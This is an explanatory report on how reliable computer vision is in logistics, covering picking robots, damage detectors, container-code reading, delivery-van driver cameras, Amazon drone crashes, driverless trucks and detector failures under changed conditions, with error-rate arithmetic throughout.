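A picking robot uses a picture of the container from above to outline each object in it. If the software merges two objects into one outline, the robot may lift both, which is called a double pick. If it splits one object into two, the robot may grip it in a bad place and drop it. In Mitash and colleagues' tests, the quality of the outlines (mAP@50) was 0.95 with up to five objects in the container and 0.38 with more than 26. The same model scored 0.25 on pictures from another warehouse and 0.11 on containers tightly packed with identical products.

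Amazon's researchers later measured whole picks instead of outlines. In *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a suction grip would hold, so that the robot could try the most promising grip first. In their training data, which came from a working warehouse, the robot succeeded about 92% of the time. The rate fell to about 81% when it chose grips at random and many items lay partly under others. From a one-week trial of about 17,000 picks, the researchers estimated that the new model would cut failed picks by 38% and dropped items by 41% compared with the previous method. It would cut double picks by only 2%, perhaps because a grip that holds one item firmly can still bring another along.

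Robots do better when they know the objects in advance. *Pickalo* (2026) tested a low-cost system that moved three kinds of known industrial part from one bin to another. It succeeded in 96% to 99% of its attempts and made about 600 picks an hour, although it didn't have to place the parts in any particular position. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) tested a supermarket robot that had 724 items to shelve. More than 98% of its operations succeeded, and every picking failure came from software that misclassified an item. But small error rates add up over a job. The robot handled about ten items per task, and 13% of its 70 tasks had at least one failure, though only one needed a person to intervene.

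Results are much worse when the robot has to pick particular objects from a pile in a set sequence, as it would to fill a customer's order. The system in *Towards Reliable Sequential Object Picking in Clutter* (2026) retrieved 68% of the objects in ten laboratory rounds. In a competition where it came second, program errors spoiled two of its three runs, and in the third it picked 11 objects, eight of them in the right sequence.

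Some failures stop the work. *Pickalo*'s robot found no safe grip in 0.6% to 4.2% of its cycles, depending on the part. *Picking Bins Empty* (2026) compares its method with a robot that relies on a stored model of each car part. The researchers ran that robot only until a perception error left it stuck and needing human help. Their own robot still could not tell when it had lifted several entangled parts.

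The rarest errors take very large samples to measure. At Amazon's damage rate for stowing, 1,000 attempts would produce two or three damaged items, far too few to compare two robots. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) used a million picks for each of two versions of a picking system to show that one missed fewer packages.

### Damage and double picks

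Mitash and colleagues also tested how well software could detect the robot's mistakes. They wrote that a warehouse typically needs to catch more than 95% of defects, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of good picks. Their image classifier caught 73% of opened or broken packages and 34% of double picks, with false alarms on 5% of good picks. A scale could catch many double picks more cheaply, because the container's list includes each product's weight.

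Damage is hard for both computer vision and people to detect. Amazon says that up to five employees check each product on its way through a warehouse, and that it is hard to keep the check in mind because they rarely find anything wrong. The retailer Wayfair developed a detector for damaged packages on conveyor belts for similar reasons, according to its paper *Real-Time Package Damage Detection at Scale*.

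The best public test is *Kaputt* (2025), a collection of 238,421 pictures of 48,376 products from Amazon's operations. About 29,000 of the pictures show damage, from small dents to leaking bottles. The main score is the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen damaged item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen intact one, so guessing gives 50%. On older collections of factory parts, the best methods reach 99.9%. These methods learn what a perfect part looks like and flag any deviation, which works when every part is identical and lies in the same position. On *Kaputt*, methods that had not trained on the collection scored at most 57%.

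Comparing pictures of warehouse goods with reference photographs to find defects works poorly because intact products also vary. A plastic bag creases differently every time, a manufacturer changes its packaging, and a box lands on its side. Researchers examined 50 false alarms from one comparison method and found that 42 came from such harmless differences. Some products have a hole or a tear printed on them as decoration. Nobody can spot a missing unit in a multipack without knowing how many there should be. Even the people who labelled the pictures made mistakes, although three of them judged each picture.

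Software trained on the damaged examples did much better, with a score of 94%. With false alarms on 1% of intact items, it found 59% of the damaged ones, well short of the 95% that Mitash and colleagues asked for. This appears to be progress over their result of 73% with five times as many false alarms, though the two kinds of damage are only roughly comparable.

However, nearly 30% of the training pictures showed damage, an unusually high share, because the researchers had collected items that staff flagged and then searched for more. When only 1% of the training pictures showed damage, the average precision fell from 91% to 58%, while random guessing would have scored 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose AI model from 2024, scored barely above chance when it looked at each picture and described any damage, but this result is a poor guide to current models.

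The rarity of damage causes a second problem once the detector is in use. Suppose, for illustration, that one item in 200 is damaged. Among 100,000 items, the trained detector would find about 297 of the 500 damaged ones and flag 995 intact ones, so 77% of its alarms would be false. It may still be useful, since a person would check about 1,300 items instead of 100,000. But 203 damaged items would go out to customers unless somebody else noticed them.

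### Container codes at gates and in yards

Unlike most licence plates, a container's code ends with a check digit, which software can use to test its reading. For CSQU3054383, the weighted sum of the first ten characters is 6,185, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, matching the final digit. If the software misreads the 8 as a 3, the sum falls by 5 × 512 to 3,625 and the remainder becomes 6, so the terminal's computer can detect the error.

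The check-digit test misses some misread container codes. The standard gives F the value 16 and P the value 27, which differ by exactly 11, so misreading a P as an F leaves the remainder unchanged. The same is true of G and Q. If the software misreads several characters at once, about one wrong code in 11 passes by chance. A terminal can catch most of these errors by also checking that the owner's letters are on the international register and that it is expecting the container.

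At a port gate, lorries pass fixed cameras slowly and at a known distance. Researchers have mostly tested gate systems on private pictures from a single port, so their high scores are hard to compare. Reading container codes from moving vehicles and drones is much harder. Gülsoylu and colleagues tested a system on their public collection of port pictures, taken by day and night and in rain and snow. It read 63% of cropped pieces of text correctly. When it also had to find the containers and the text, it correctly identified 27% of the containers, and 39% of its identifications were right. The overall accuracy of 19% counts both misses and wrong identifications as errors. These figures do not support the abstract's description of the system as reliable.

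Two-thirds of the markings were smaller in area than a 32-by-32-pixel square. Drones identified 30% of units and ground vehicles 19%, because drones can hover while taking a picture, whereas ground vehicles keep moving, which blurs theirs. These results are for single pictures, and video would give the system more chances to read each marking, as it does with licence plates. The 39% precision looks too low for a system that rejects most misreadings by their check digit, so it probably includes readings that the check would have rejected, or trailer plates, which have no check digit.

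A drone can count warehouse stock by flying along the racks, photographing the label on each pallet and comparing the numbers with the stock list. If it reads nothing in a slot, the slot may be empty or the label may be torn or hidden, so somebody has to check before the company writes off the goods. A fixed camera can repeat the count all day but cannot see a pallet that stands behind another.

Railways have long sent unreadable wagon codes to a person. The system in *Automatic Counting and Identification of Train Wagons* (2020) rejects a Brazilian wagon code if the check digit is wrong or if the software reads several characters with low confidence. An operator can then look at the pictures, correct the code and report a wagon whose number is hidden by graffiti.

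### Cheap errors and the people who pay for the others

Amazon's stowing robot is nearly as fast as a person, but a police force could not accept a system that failed as often. In a warehouse, the operator controls the lighting, the camera positions and, to some extent, what arrives. A second check takes a barcode scan or a few seconds of somebody's time, whereas armed officers may have to check a wrong number plate match at the roadside. An item that the robot can't place goes back to the rack, or to a person, without harm to anyone.

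Reliability depends on the system detecting its own failures. Hudson and colleagues found that the robot generally dropped items for the same reasons it returned others to the rack, but had carried on because it did not detect the problem. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin. Because the toy gave way, the sensors detected nothing unusual and the robot let go.

Unnoticed errors can affect workers and customers. Mitash and colleagues warn that a wrong identification can cause a product to get lost in the warehouse. If a robot picks two items instead of one, the bin holds fewer items than the record shows, and the next worker to open it may look careless or dishonest. A customer who receives the wrong product has to persuade a company whose records show that it sent the right one. How often this happens is unknown, but where the robot photographs every transfer,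 the company can easily keep the pictures and check them before it blames anyone.

Errors are more serious when computer vision is used to protect people, because an injury can't be corrected like a misplaced item. A forklift at 10 km/h travels 1.4 metres in the half-second that a camera system might need to detect someone and sound an alarm, before the driver begins to brake. If people cross forklifts' paths 200 times a day and the system misses 1% of these crossings, it fails to give a warning twice a day. The driver will usually see the person anyway, so the camera can still reduce the risk as long as drivers don't start to rely on it. People who crouch behind a pallet or carry a large box are likely to be the hardest for the system to detect, and they are also hard for the driver to see.

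Software that looks for hazards more generally does not yet match a trained person. *LogiScope-VQA* (2026) tested current vision-language models with multiple-choice questions about pictures of dangerous situations in logistics. The best models did slightly better than untrained students and far worse than a logistics expert. They did not lack knowledge but missed small details, partly because surveillance cameras take wide, cluttered pictures at low resolution. The multiple-choice questions also signalled that there was something to look for, a cue that software monitoring a live camera would not have.

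Robots may also prevent some injuries. Amazon's stowing robot gives priority to the top shelves, which people can reach only with a step ladder. Hudson and colleagues estimate that leaving all the top rows to robots would make the human stowers 4.5% faster. But their observers recorded only outcomes for the goods, not injuries to workers. To find out whether the work has become safer, Amazon would have to compare injuries per hour worked on floors with and without the robots, and include the people who feed the machines and clear up after them.

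## How reliable are the cameras in delivery vehicles and drones?

Once a parcel leaves the warehouse, the operator no longer controls the lighting, the weather or who else is nearby. In vans and lorries, cameras film the driver and the road, and software flags driving it classes as unsafe. Cameras and other sensors also help steer drones, pavement robots and driverless trucks. Drivers can lose money if the software flags them wrongly, and a steering error can cause a 38-kilogram drone to crash onto a garage.

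### From a glance to a flag

Amazon began fitting its delivery vans with cameras made by Netradyne in 2021. According to Royle (2023), four lenses continuously film the road, the driver and the sides of the van, and the software flags 16 kinds of violation, including speeding, hard braking, missed stop signs and distracted driving.

Driver-monitoring systems commonly infer distraction from head position. The software locates the eyes, nose and chin, calculates which way the face points, and flags an event if the driver looks away from the road for longer than a set time, say two seconds. A driver checking a side street before pulling out makes much the same movement as one looking at a shop window. For drowsiness, a common measure is the share of time that the eyelids are at least 80% closed. Fifteen blinks a minute of 0.2 seconds each take up 5% of the time, so the alert threshold has to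 be well above that. Sunglasses can defeat both measures by hiding the eyes.

To detect close following, software can estimate the distance to the vehicle in front from its width in the picture:

distance = focal length in pixels × real width / width in pixels

time gap = distance / the van's own speed

A camera that estimates following distance from the width of the vehicle ahead can get it wrong if the software misidentifies the vehicle. With a focal length of 1,400 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide that covers 84 pixels is 30 metres away, a gap of 1.5 seconds at 72 km/h. A lorry 2.5 metres wide at the same distance covers 117 pixels. If the software treats it as a car, it calculates a distance of 21.5 metres and a gap of 1.1 seconds, which may be short enough to falsely flag the driver for following too closely. Even when the measurement is correct, the driver can be blamed for a gap that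 someone else caused. Carscoops reported one driver's complaint that cars cut into his lane whenever he needed to turn right and that the camera then shouted at him.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI failures, reproduces an Oklahoma driver's account in which stop signs caused most of the false flags. He said the system flagged drivers who stopped beyond the sign to see round a bush, confused yield signs with stop signs, and a few times reported a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. The last two are recognition errors, but in the first case the software may have measured the stop correctly and applied a rule that did not suit the junction.

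### Scores, pay and appeals

Each event affects the driver's weekly score. HotHardware's *Why Are Amazon's AI Camera Overlords Punishing Good Delivery Drivers?* describes four ratings, from "Fantastic" to "Poor". The drivers work for contractors, and Amazon rates each contractor on the results of all its drivers. That rating determines whether the contractor receives extra income, while drivers' bonuses and prizes depend on their own scores.

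A small error rate matters more to careful drivers than to careless ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose each driver passes 300 stop signs a week, and the system catches every real violation but wrongly flags one in 200 correct stops. A driver who misses one sign gets about 1.5 false flags and one true one, so 60% of the flags are wrong. A driver who misses 30 signs gets about 31 flags, of which only 4% are wrong. A score based on these flags would still distinguish the two drivers, but it would rank careful drivers poorly because most of the difference between their scores would be luck.

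Amazon says contractors can appeal against an event and have it removed from the scorecard. Washington Examiner's *Amazon’s AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul* points out that appeals take contractors time and effort. At the invented error rate, a firm with 30 drivers would have 45 false stop-sign flags a week to find and contest. Drivers told the news site Motherboard that managers often dismissed their objections, according to Entrepreneur. Some drivers covered the cameras with stickers or wore sunglasses to avoid flags, and others stopped twice at each junction, once for the camera and once where they could see the traffic. These accounts come from a small number of drivers in the programme's early years, so they show what kinds of error occurred but not how common the errors were then or are with current software.

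Amazon says the cameras prevent crashes. It reported that after installation accidents fell by 48%, stop sign and signal violations by 77%, distracted driving by 75% and driving without a seat belt by 60%. Video can also clear a driver blamed for a collision. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, nobody outside Amazon knows how it collected the earlier figures, and drivers may have changed their behaviour to avoid false flags rather than to drive more safely. The cameras themselves count violations, so this objection is strong for violations but weaker for accidents. Still, the 48% fall in accidents means little without the number of accidents. It could be chance if accidents fell from 25 to 13, but not if they fell from 2,500 to 1,300.

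Research not funded by vendors is older and measured different things. In 2010 the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, working for the US regulator of truck safety, studied two haulage firms that had fitted event-triggered cameras and whose managers used the clips to coach drivers. Over 13 weeks, risky events per mile fell by 38% at one firm and 52% at the other. The study counted risky events rather than crashes and had no comparison group. The coaching may have contributed as much as the cameras, so an operator that only deducts points cannot assume it will get the same result.

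### How a drone measures height and avoids obstacles

Amazon's MK30 drone takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises like an aeroplane and drops the parcel from about 4 metres above the customer's garden. It needs to measure its height, find clear space beneath it and avoid obstacles.

Lidar measures height by timing a laser pulse to the ground and back:

height = speed of light × travel time / 2

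A light pulse takes about 440 nanoseconds to return from 66 metres and 27 from 4 metres. Rain or dust near the sensor can reflect the pulse early, and the software may then calculate that the ground is closer than it is.

If Amazon's drone meets bad weather, an obstacle or another aircraft, or if several systems fail, it can begin what the company calls a safe contingent landing. It switches to vertical flight and uses its onboard perception system to look for a clear spot, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US government's auditors, lists technologies based on GPS, sensors and radar for avoiding other aircraft. Many aircraft broadcast their position, but cranes and cables don't, so the drone has to detect them or the operator has to know they are there.

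Cables are especially hard to detect. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cable one centimetre thick is one pixel wide from 10 metres away.

### What failed in the crashes

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, attributed the loss of engine power to an incorrect altitude indication caused by a recent software update, according to the copy of its entry in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, a Bloomberg report carried by SupplyChainBrain, adds that faulty lidar readings led the software to register a landing and switch off the propellers, at 66 metres in one case and 56 in the other. Bloomberg reported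 that the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain, whereas FLYING, citing the NTSB's final report, said there was no rain in the area that day. Both accounts agree on the wrong altitude and the software update, and neither attributes the crashes to the cameras.

The previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in on touchdown. Its software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors detected one, so a false lidar reading alone would not have been enough. Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the prongs' function. After the crashes, Amazon changed the software to use several inputs so that one bad lidar reading could not cause an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved changes to the altitude system in March 2025.

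A test crash on 21 February 2025 came closer to a failure of perception. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), staff had deliberately put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended as intended, but struck the cart. It came to rest on the ground, rose again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB attributed the crash to the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle. It did not identify the sensor involved or explain the second ascent, and its investigators did not visit the site.

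The best-documented failure in customer service involved a crane. On 1 October 2025 two MK30s hit the same one in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The NTSB's factual record, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), gives the following sequence for the morning:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstruction |
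| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits it |
| 09:56 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

The drones' planned height was about 200 feet (61 metres), almost exactly the height of the crane's tip. Amazon's crews normally scanned the surroundings twice a day, so a crane could stand for hours before anyone recorded it. The drones' own sensors were the remaining safeguard, but neither drone avoided the boom. The record shows that the second drone left seven minutes after the first collision. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a group of private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle point to a systemic problem, and the timing supports that view. FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* reports that Amazon found no fault in the drones and added inspections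 for cranes. The inspections address the mapping problem, but they don't explain why the sensors failed to prevent the collisions. The NTSB's record gives no probable cause.

Later incidents mostly happened close to homes. In November 2025 an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it rose from a garden in Waco, Texas, and made a controlled landing. The NTSB did not investigate because nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. In February 2026 another hit an apartment building in Richardson, near Dallas, according to AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026). *Amazon's drone fleet is expanding sixfold in America* (Popa, 2026) reports that one came down in a garden in Darlington, England, on 29 July and that Amazon blamed contact with an object, not a fault in the aircraft. Britain's accident investigators have opened an inquiry.

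The latest crash took place in Huntington Woods, Michigan, on 20 November 2026. *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026), citing the FAA's preliminary notice, reports that the drone was taking off after a delivery when it struck a fibre-optic cable and a garage and became tangled in power lines. *Amazon Drone Damages Michigan Resident’s Garage* (Daleo, 2026) reports that nobody was injured and that Amazon offered to pay for repairs. Like the Waco drone, this one hit a cable while climbing away from a customer's home. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest testing the climb as thoroughly as the landing.

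### Crashes per delivery

Amazon had made hundreds of thousands of drone deliveries in 2026 by mid-August, at a rate of thousands a day, according to *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026), an article on the company's own site. Assuming 500,000 deliveries by the end of November, the crashes in Richardson, Darlington and Huntington Woods would amount to about one for every 170,000 deliveries. If crashes happen at random, three are compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 57,000 and one in 800,000. The rate would be higher if the press missed other crashes.

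Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At one crash per 170,000 deliveries, that would mean about 3,000 crashes a year. A record without injuries does not prove much at the present scale either. If an event has not happened in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 500,000 deliveries without an injury, the risk could therefore be as high as one in 170,000, or about 3,000 injuries a year at the 2030 volume. The true risk may be far lower, but 500,000 deliveries are too few to establish that.

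The numbers are even smaller in Britain, where the Darlington site could make at most 100 deliveries a day, on weekdays in daylight and fair weather, or about 26,000 a year. With so few flights, a single crash is almost no guide to the underlying rate. The UK's aviation regulator nevertheless approved an expansion to about 8,000 customers in November 2026, according to STAT Times' *Amazon Prime Air secures world’s first SAIL 4 approval in the UK* (2026). Because the flight record was too short, the regulator had to rely mainly on evidence about the design and the procedures.

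A rate per delivery also combines different aircraft. Flights made before the altitude software changed in 2025 are weak evidence of how the current software performs, and test crashes, in which engineers deliberately cause failures, do not belong in the same total as customer deliveries.

### Pavement robots and driverless trucks

Pavement robots move at about walking pace, so a missed obstacle usually causes a bump rather than a serious injury. Starship, one of the largest operators, reported more than eight million deliveries by spring 2025, but that total gives no accident rate without a matching count of collisions. In September 2025 a robot run by another company, Serve Robotics, stopped in front of a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, and the two collided. A robot that stops whenever it detects someone may be safe for pedestrians who can step round it, but it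 may block people who can't.

High speed makes perception much harder for lorries. A loaded lorry at 105 km/h needs roughly 160 metres to stop, so its cameras, radar and lidar have to identify a person or a lost tyre from farther away than that. Aurora, an American developer, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. That October it reported that its lorries had covered 100,000 driverless miles with no collision that it attributed to its software. American lorries have about 1.6 police-reported crashes per million miles, so an ordinary fleet would also cover 100,000 miles without one about 85% of the time. Aurora's claim excludes collisions caused by other drivers, which the national figure includes.

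Fatal crashes are even rarer, at about 1.8 for every 100 million miles that American trucks drive. To show with 95% confidence that driverless trucks do no worse, a company would need nearly 170 million miles without a fatal crash, and more if one occurred. Until then, it can compare more common events, such as all collisions or hard braking, as long as it counts them the same way for its own trucks and for human drivers on the same roads.

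## Why do systems that pass tests fail in use?

A detector learns from one set of pictures and is then used on another. Researchers call any difference between the two sets distribution shift, such as a change in the weather, the camera's position, the vehicles on the road or the video quality. Small differences can matter because a detector may rely on only a few details of an object. In *RT-SDGOD*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) covered or blurred parts of pictures in which a detector had confidently found something. Disturbing a random patch hardly changed the score, but disturbing the small area the network had responded to most lowered it sharply. Fog, rain or a passing lorry can hide such an area too.

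### Rain, fog and darkness

Researchers can isolate the effect of weather by running the same software on the same road in different conditions. In *The Impact of Weather, Lighting, and Camera Viewpoint*, Elshebli, Erdos and colleagues (2026) filmed a two-lane highway in Győr, Hungary, from a pedestrian bridge. They recorded one hour for each combination of five conditions and three camera positions, ran a small YOLO detector and a simple tracker on all the footage, and compared the results with a manual count. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector only on street pictures taken on clear days and measured how many people and vehicles it missed in other conditions.

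| Condition | Győr: vehicles missed | Győr: share of counts that were false | Zhang and colleagues: objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1.7% | 2.4% | 8.6% |
| Rainy day (Győr) or rainy dusk (Zhang) | 3.4% | 2.3% | 16.9% |
| Foggy day | 4.8% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| Clear night | 0.4% | 0.4% | 11.9% |
| Rainy night | 0.5% | 0.3% | 26.7% |

The Győr figures are averages over the three camera positions. Fog roughly tripled the misses in both studies, but the night results differ widely. Street lamps lit the road in Győr, and the evening recordings had far less traffic than those from the morning peak, so fewer vehicles hid one another. Elshebli and colleagues point out that they cannot separate the effects of light and traffic. Their tracker also had many frames to detect each vehicle, whereas Zhang and colleagues' detector had a single picture. The good night results in Győr therefore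 do not show that the system would work as well at night on a busy or unlit road.

The Győr recordings also show how the errors arise. Fog softened the edges of vehicles, and the software sometimes drew a box so small that its minimum-size rule discarded it. On wet roads, reflections and headlight glare made the software detect vehicles that were not there. It lost dark cars more often in both rain and fog. The site was favourable, with light traffic and a clear view from above. One person did all the manual counting, even in fog. Elshebli and colleagues cite a study of ordinary public webcams in which the best YOLO version reached an F1 score of only 0.75, compared with 0.95 or more in every condition in Győr.

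*Benchmarking UAV-based Vehicle Re-Identification under Simulated Weather Conditions* (2026) tested how well software could recognise the same vehicle in different drone pictures. Simulated rain reduced performance more than simulated fog did in nearly all settings.

Simulated weather lets researchers compare the same scene with and without rain, but it can mislead a buyer. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open video models with multiple-choice questions about clips with simulated faults, from snow to a wet lens, and their accuracy fell by 7.8 to 11.4 percentage points. On driving clips, Google's Gemma 4 beat NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2, a model of similar size, by 3.4 to 7.0 points in simulated rain, snow, fog and darkness, but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points on footage filmed in those conditions. The scenes and questions also differed, so the weather may not explain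 the whole reversal, but a buyer who relied on the simulation would have chosen the model that did worse on real footage. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model on the real footage, still got about one in seven of the most basic questions about rainy drives wrong.

### A new camera and a new street

Camera position made no significant difference in Győr when the researchers averaged over the conditions. But all three positions were at the same height on the same bridge, so the result is weak evidence about low roadside cameras, where one lorry can hide two lanes. Public training pictures from roadside cameras are scarce and cover a narrow range of viewpoints, according to *2.5D Object Detection for Intelligent Roadside Infrastructure* (2025).

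In *Comparative Analysis of Traffic Detection Using Deep Learning*, Porto, Sampaio and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors work at an unfamiliar junction. They trained four detectors on 10,000 pictures from a general traffic collection, then tested them on that collection and on pictures from one junction in Debrecen, Hungary. The Debrecen set, called DebStreet, has 682 pictures with 3,256 vehicles, all from one camera at the height of a traffic light. Finally, they continued the training with some of the Debrecen pictures and tested the detectors on the rest.

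| Detector | Recall, general pictures | Recall, Debrecen | Recall, Debrecen after local training | Counting error per picture, before and after local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 74% | 56% | 99.9% | 2.1 and 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 63% | 85% | 99.7% | 0.9 and 0.09 |
| SABL | 79% | 79% | 99.3% | 0.8 and 0.04 |
| DETR | 65% | 47% | 99.4% | 2.5 and 0.24 |

The average Debrecen picture showed about five vehicles, so a count with an error of 2.1 is useless. YOLOv8 had made the smallest counting errors of the four models on the general pictures, so a city relying on that test would have installed it. Faster R-CNN, the oldest design, had done poorly on that test but found the most vehicles at the new site.

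Local training removed nearly all the misses and took little labelling. If drawing a box takes ten seconds, one person could label all 3,256 vehicles in about nine hours. But the training and test pictures came from the same camera, with the same background and little variation in weather or light. The 99.9% figure therefore applies to that view in similar conditions, and the system would need testing again at another junction or in snow.

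### Damaged video, moved cameras and updates

Image faults can also reduce a system's accuracy when nothing in the street has changed. In *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a test on surveillance footage, severe motion blur cut one detector's mean average precision to about a third of its value under slight blur. He et al. also simulated transmission faults. One of the two best open models answered 86% of questions correctly on videos with data errors, 81% on heavily compressed videos and 74% on videos with part of the lens covered. Each fault had its own set of videos, so the ranking is approximate.

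Dropped frames mainly affect the tracker. With the settings used in Győr, the tracker matches two boxes to the same vehicle only if their overlap (IoU) is at least 0.3, and it accepts a track only after three matches.

- At 30 frames a second it moves 0.46 metres between frames, and the overlap is 0.81.
- At 5 frames a second it moves 2.8 metres, and the overlap is 0.24.

A new track starts with no known speed, so the tracker cannot allow for the car's movement between frames. It finds no match and starts another track in every frame. The system never counts the car, even though the detector found it each time.

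When a knock or a loose bolt moves a camera, the zones that staff have drawn no longer fit the street, as happened in the French trial. For a camera at height H that tilts slightly, a line drawn on the road at distance d shifts by roughly

shift = tilt in radians × (d² + H²) / H

If a camera mounted 7 metres up tilts by one degree, a detection line 20 metres away shifts by about 1 metre and a line 40 metres away by about 4 metres. A waiting car may then be outside its detection zone, so the signal controller receives no request for a green light.

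A software update can change the scale of the scores, so the old threshold lets through more false alarms or hides more real cases. An update can also improve the maker's test results while making the system worse in use. In one setting of a study by He and colleagues, training on simulated bad weather was extended from half a pass through the pictures to two passes. The model's accuracy on simulated clips rose from 85.7% to 87.4%, but its accuracy on real ones fell from 77.8% to 75.0%. An operator can guard against this by comparing the old and new versions on the same labelled recordings from its own cameras before installing the update.

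### Why nobody notices

A detector discards every object that scores below the threshold, so a missed vehicle, unlike a false alarm, leaves no picture that somebody can check. The totals may also look normal. In the Győr fog the software missed 4.8% of vehicles, yet by the averages above its count was only about 1% too low, because false counts offset most of the misses.

Staff who judge a system by its alerts don't see the objects it misses, so worse conditions can make it look better to them. As Zhang and colleagues made the simulated weather more severe, their detectors missed more objects, while the share of false reports fell slightly. In Debrecen, before local training, 93% of YOLOv8's reports were correct, but it missed 44% of the vehicles.

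The confidence score gives little warning of failure, because it measures how strongly an image resembles the classes in the training set, not the chance that the answer is right on this street. Software that mistakes an auto-rickshaw for a car may still give that label a high score, and an object it misses gets no score at all. Average scores can also hide failures. Zhang and colleagues' detector had a higher mean average precision in fog (48%) than on rainy nights (34%), though it missed slightly more objects in fog. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors moved from one setting to another, progress on such benchmarks can overstate robustness in use, partly because missing a critical object matters far more than a small change in the average.

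Vision-language models can miss real accidents and report ones that did not happen. *CCTVBench* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took 305 videos of real accidents and used a video generator to make a version of each without the accident. It then asked the same two yes-or-no questions about both versions. One described the real video correctly and the other was plausible but false, so the right answer to both was no for the version without the accident. GPT-5 mini answered yes to at least one question about that version in about 45% of cases. It got all four answers right in 26% of cases, compared with 6% for guessing.

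By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite hardly ever raised an alarm when Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* They showed it surveillance clips of one to three seconds and asked whether each contained abnormal behaviour. Nearly all its alarms were correct, but it usually found fewer than one in ten of the abnormal clips. When the researchers added a list of events to look for, the best version found 53% of them, and 81% of its alarms were correct. That second figure would be lower on an ordinary street, where such events are much rarer.

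The two studies may have reached different results because they worded their questions differently. Models tend to answer yes when a question mentions a collision and no when it asks openly about anything abnormal. Both tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Operators can check by testing a model on clips from their own cameras, including many in which nothing happens. Written summaries need the same check because they may contain invented details, according to *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025). Staff who search only the summaries would not see where they differ from the video.

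### What helps

Site calibration is usually the first remedy because it needs no new model. SNCF's station alerts and one of the counting tools in Split became more accurate after it, though neither case was a controlled test. To measure the gain properly, staff can choose zones, delays and thresholds using footage from several days, including some with bad weather, and test those settings on footage from other days. The test needs to count misses as well as false alarms.

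Retraining on local pictures has the strongest measured effect, as in Debrecen, and the gains without them are smaller. Zhang and colleagues trained their detector to draw on more parts of each object, and its misses in fog fell from 28.6% to 24.5%. Training on simulated bad weather raised the accuracy of one of He and colleagues' models on real footage from 76.7% to 81.1%. In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), artificial night pictures helped a detector trained on daytime pictures when real night pictures were scarce, but helped less as more real ones became available.

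A second sensor helps if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of vehicles and their misses are unrelated. A system that accepts a report from either one misses only 0.25%, but it produces the false alarms of both. A system that requires both reports has few false alarms but misses almost 10%. The benefit is smaller when the misses are related, for example when a lorry hides a car from both sensors.

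Staff can measure misses directly by staging events, as the French committee had wanted. If they leave a bag in view 60 times and the software reports it every time, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such bags in those conditions. If all 60 trials take place on one sunny morning, the result does not show how well the software works in rain.

Sampling footage works well for traffic counts, since a single hour contains hundreds of vehicles, but it is slow for rare events. In the earlier invented example, the camera flags 950 of the 1,000 drivers holding phones among 100,000 drivers. The 50 it misses are spread among 98,060 unflagged pictures, so a reviewer has to look at about 2,000 pictures to find one. Reviewing pictures that scored just below the threshold finds misses faster, but it overlooks phones that the software scored very low.

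Some monitoring needs no labelled pictures. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* uses a statistical distance between two sets of pictures, which could indicate when a model needs retraining. *LanePerf* (2025) estimates a lane detector's accuracy in a new place from the network's internal features. Such figures can show which cameras need checking, but they do not replace counting the errors, because pictures can change a lot without causing any.

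An alarm for a moved camera is simpler. Software compares fixed landmarks, such as the corners of buildings, with a reference picture. With a focal length of 1,400 pixels, the one-degree tilt above moves the whole picture by about 24 pixels, which is easy to detect. Software can also detect a dirty or unfocused lens from a lasting loss of sharpness. Staff can test both alarms by nudging the camera and covering the lens.

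### People who defeat cameras on purpose

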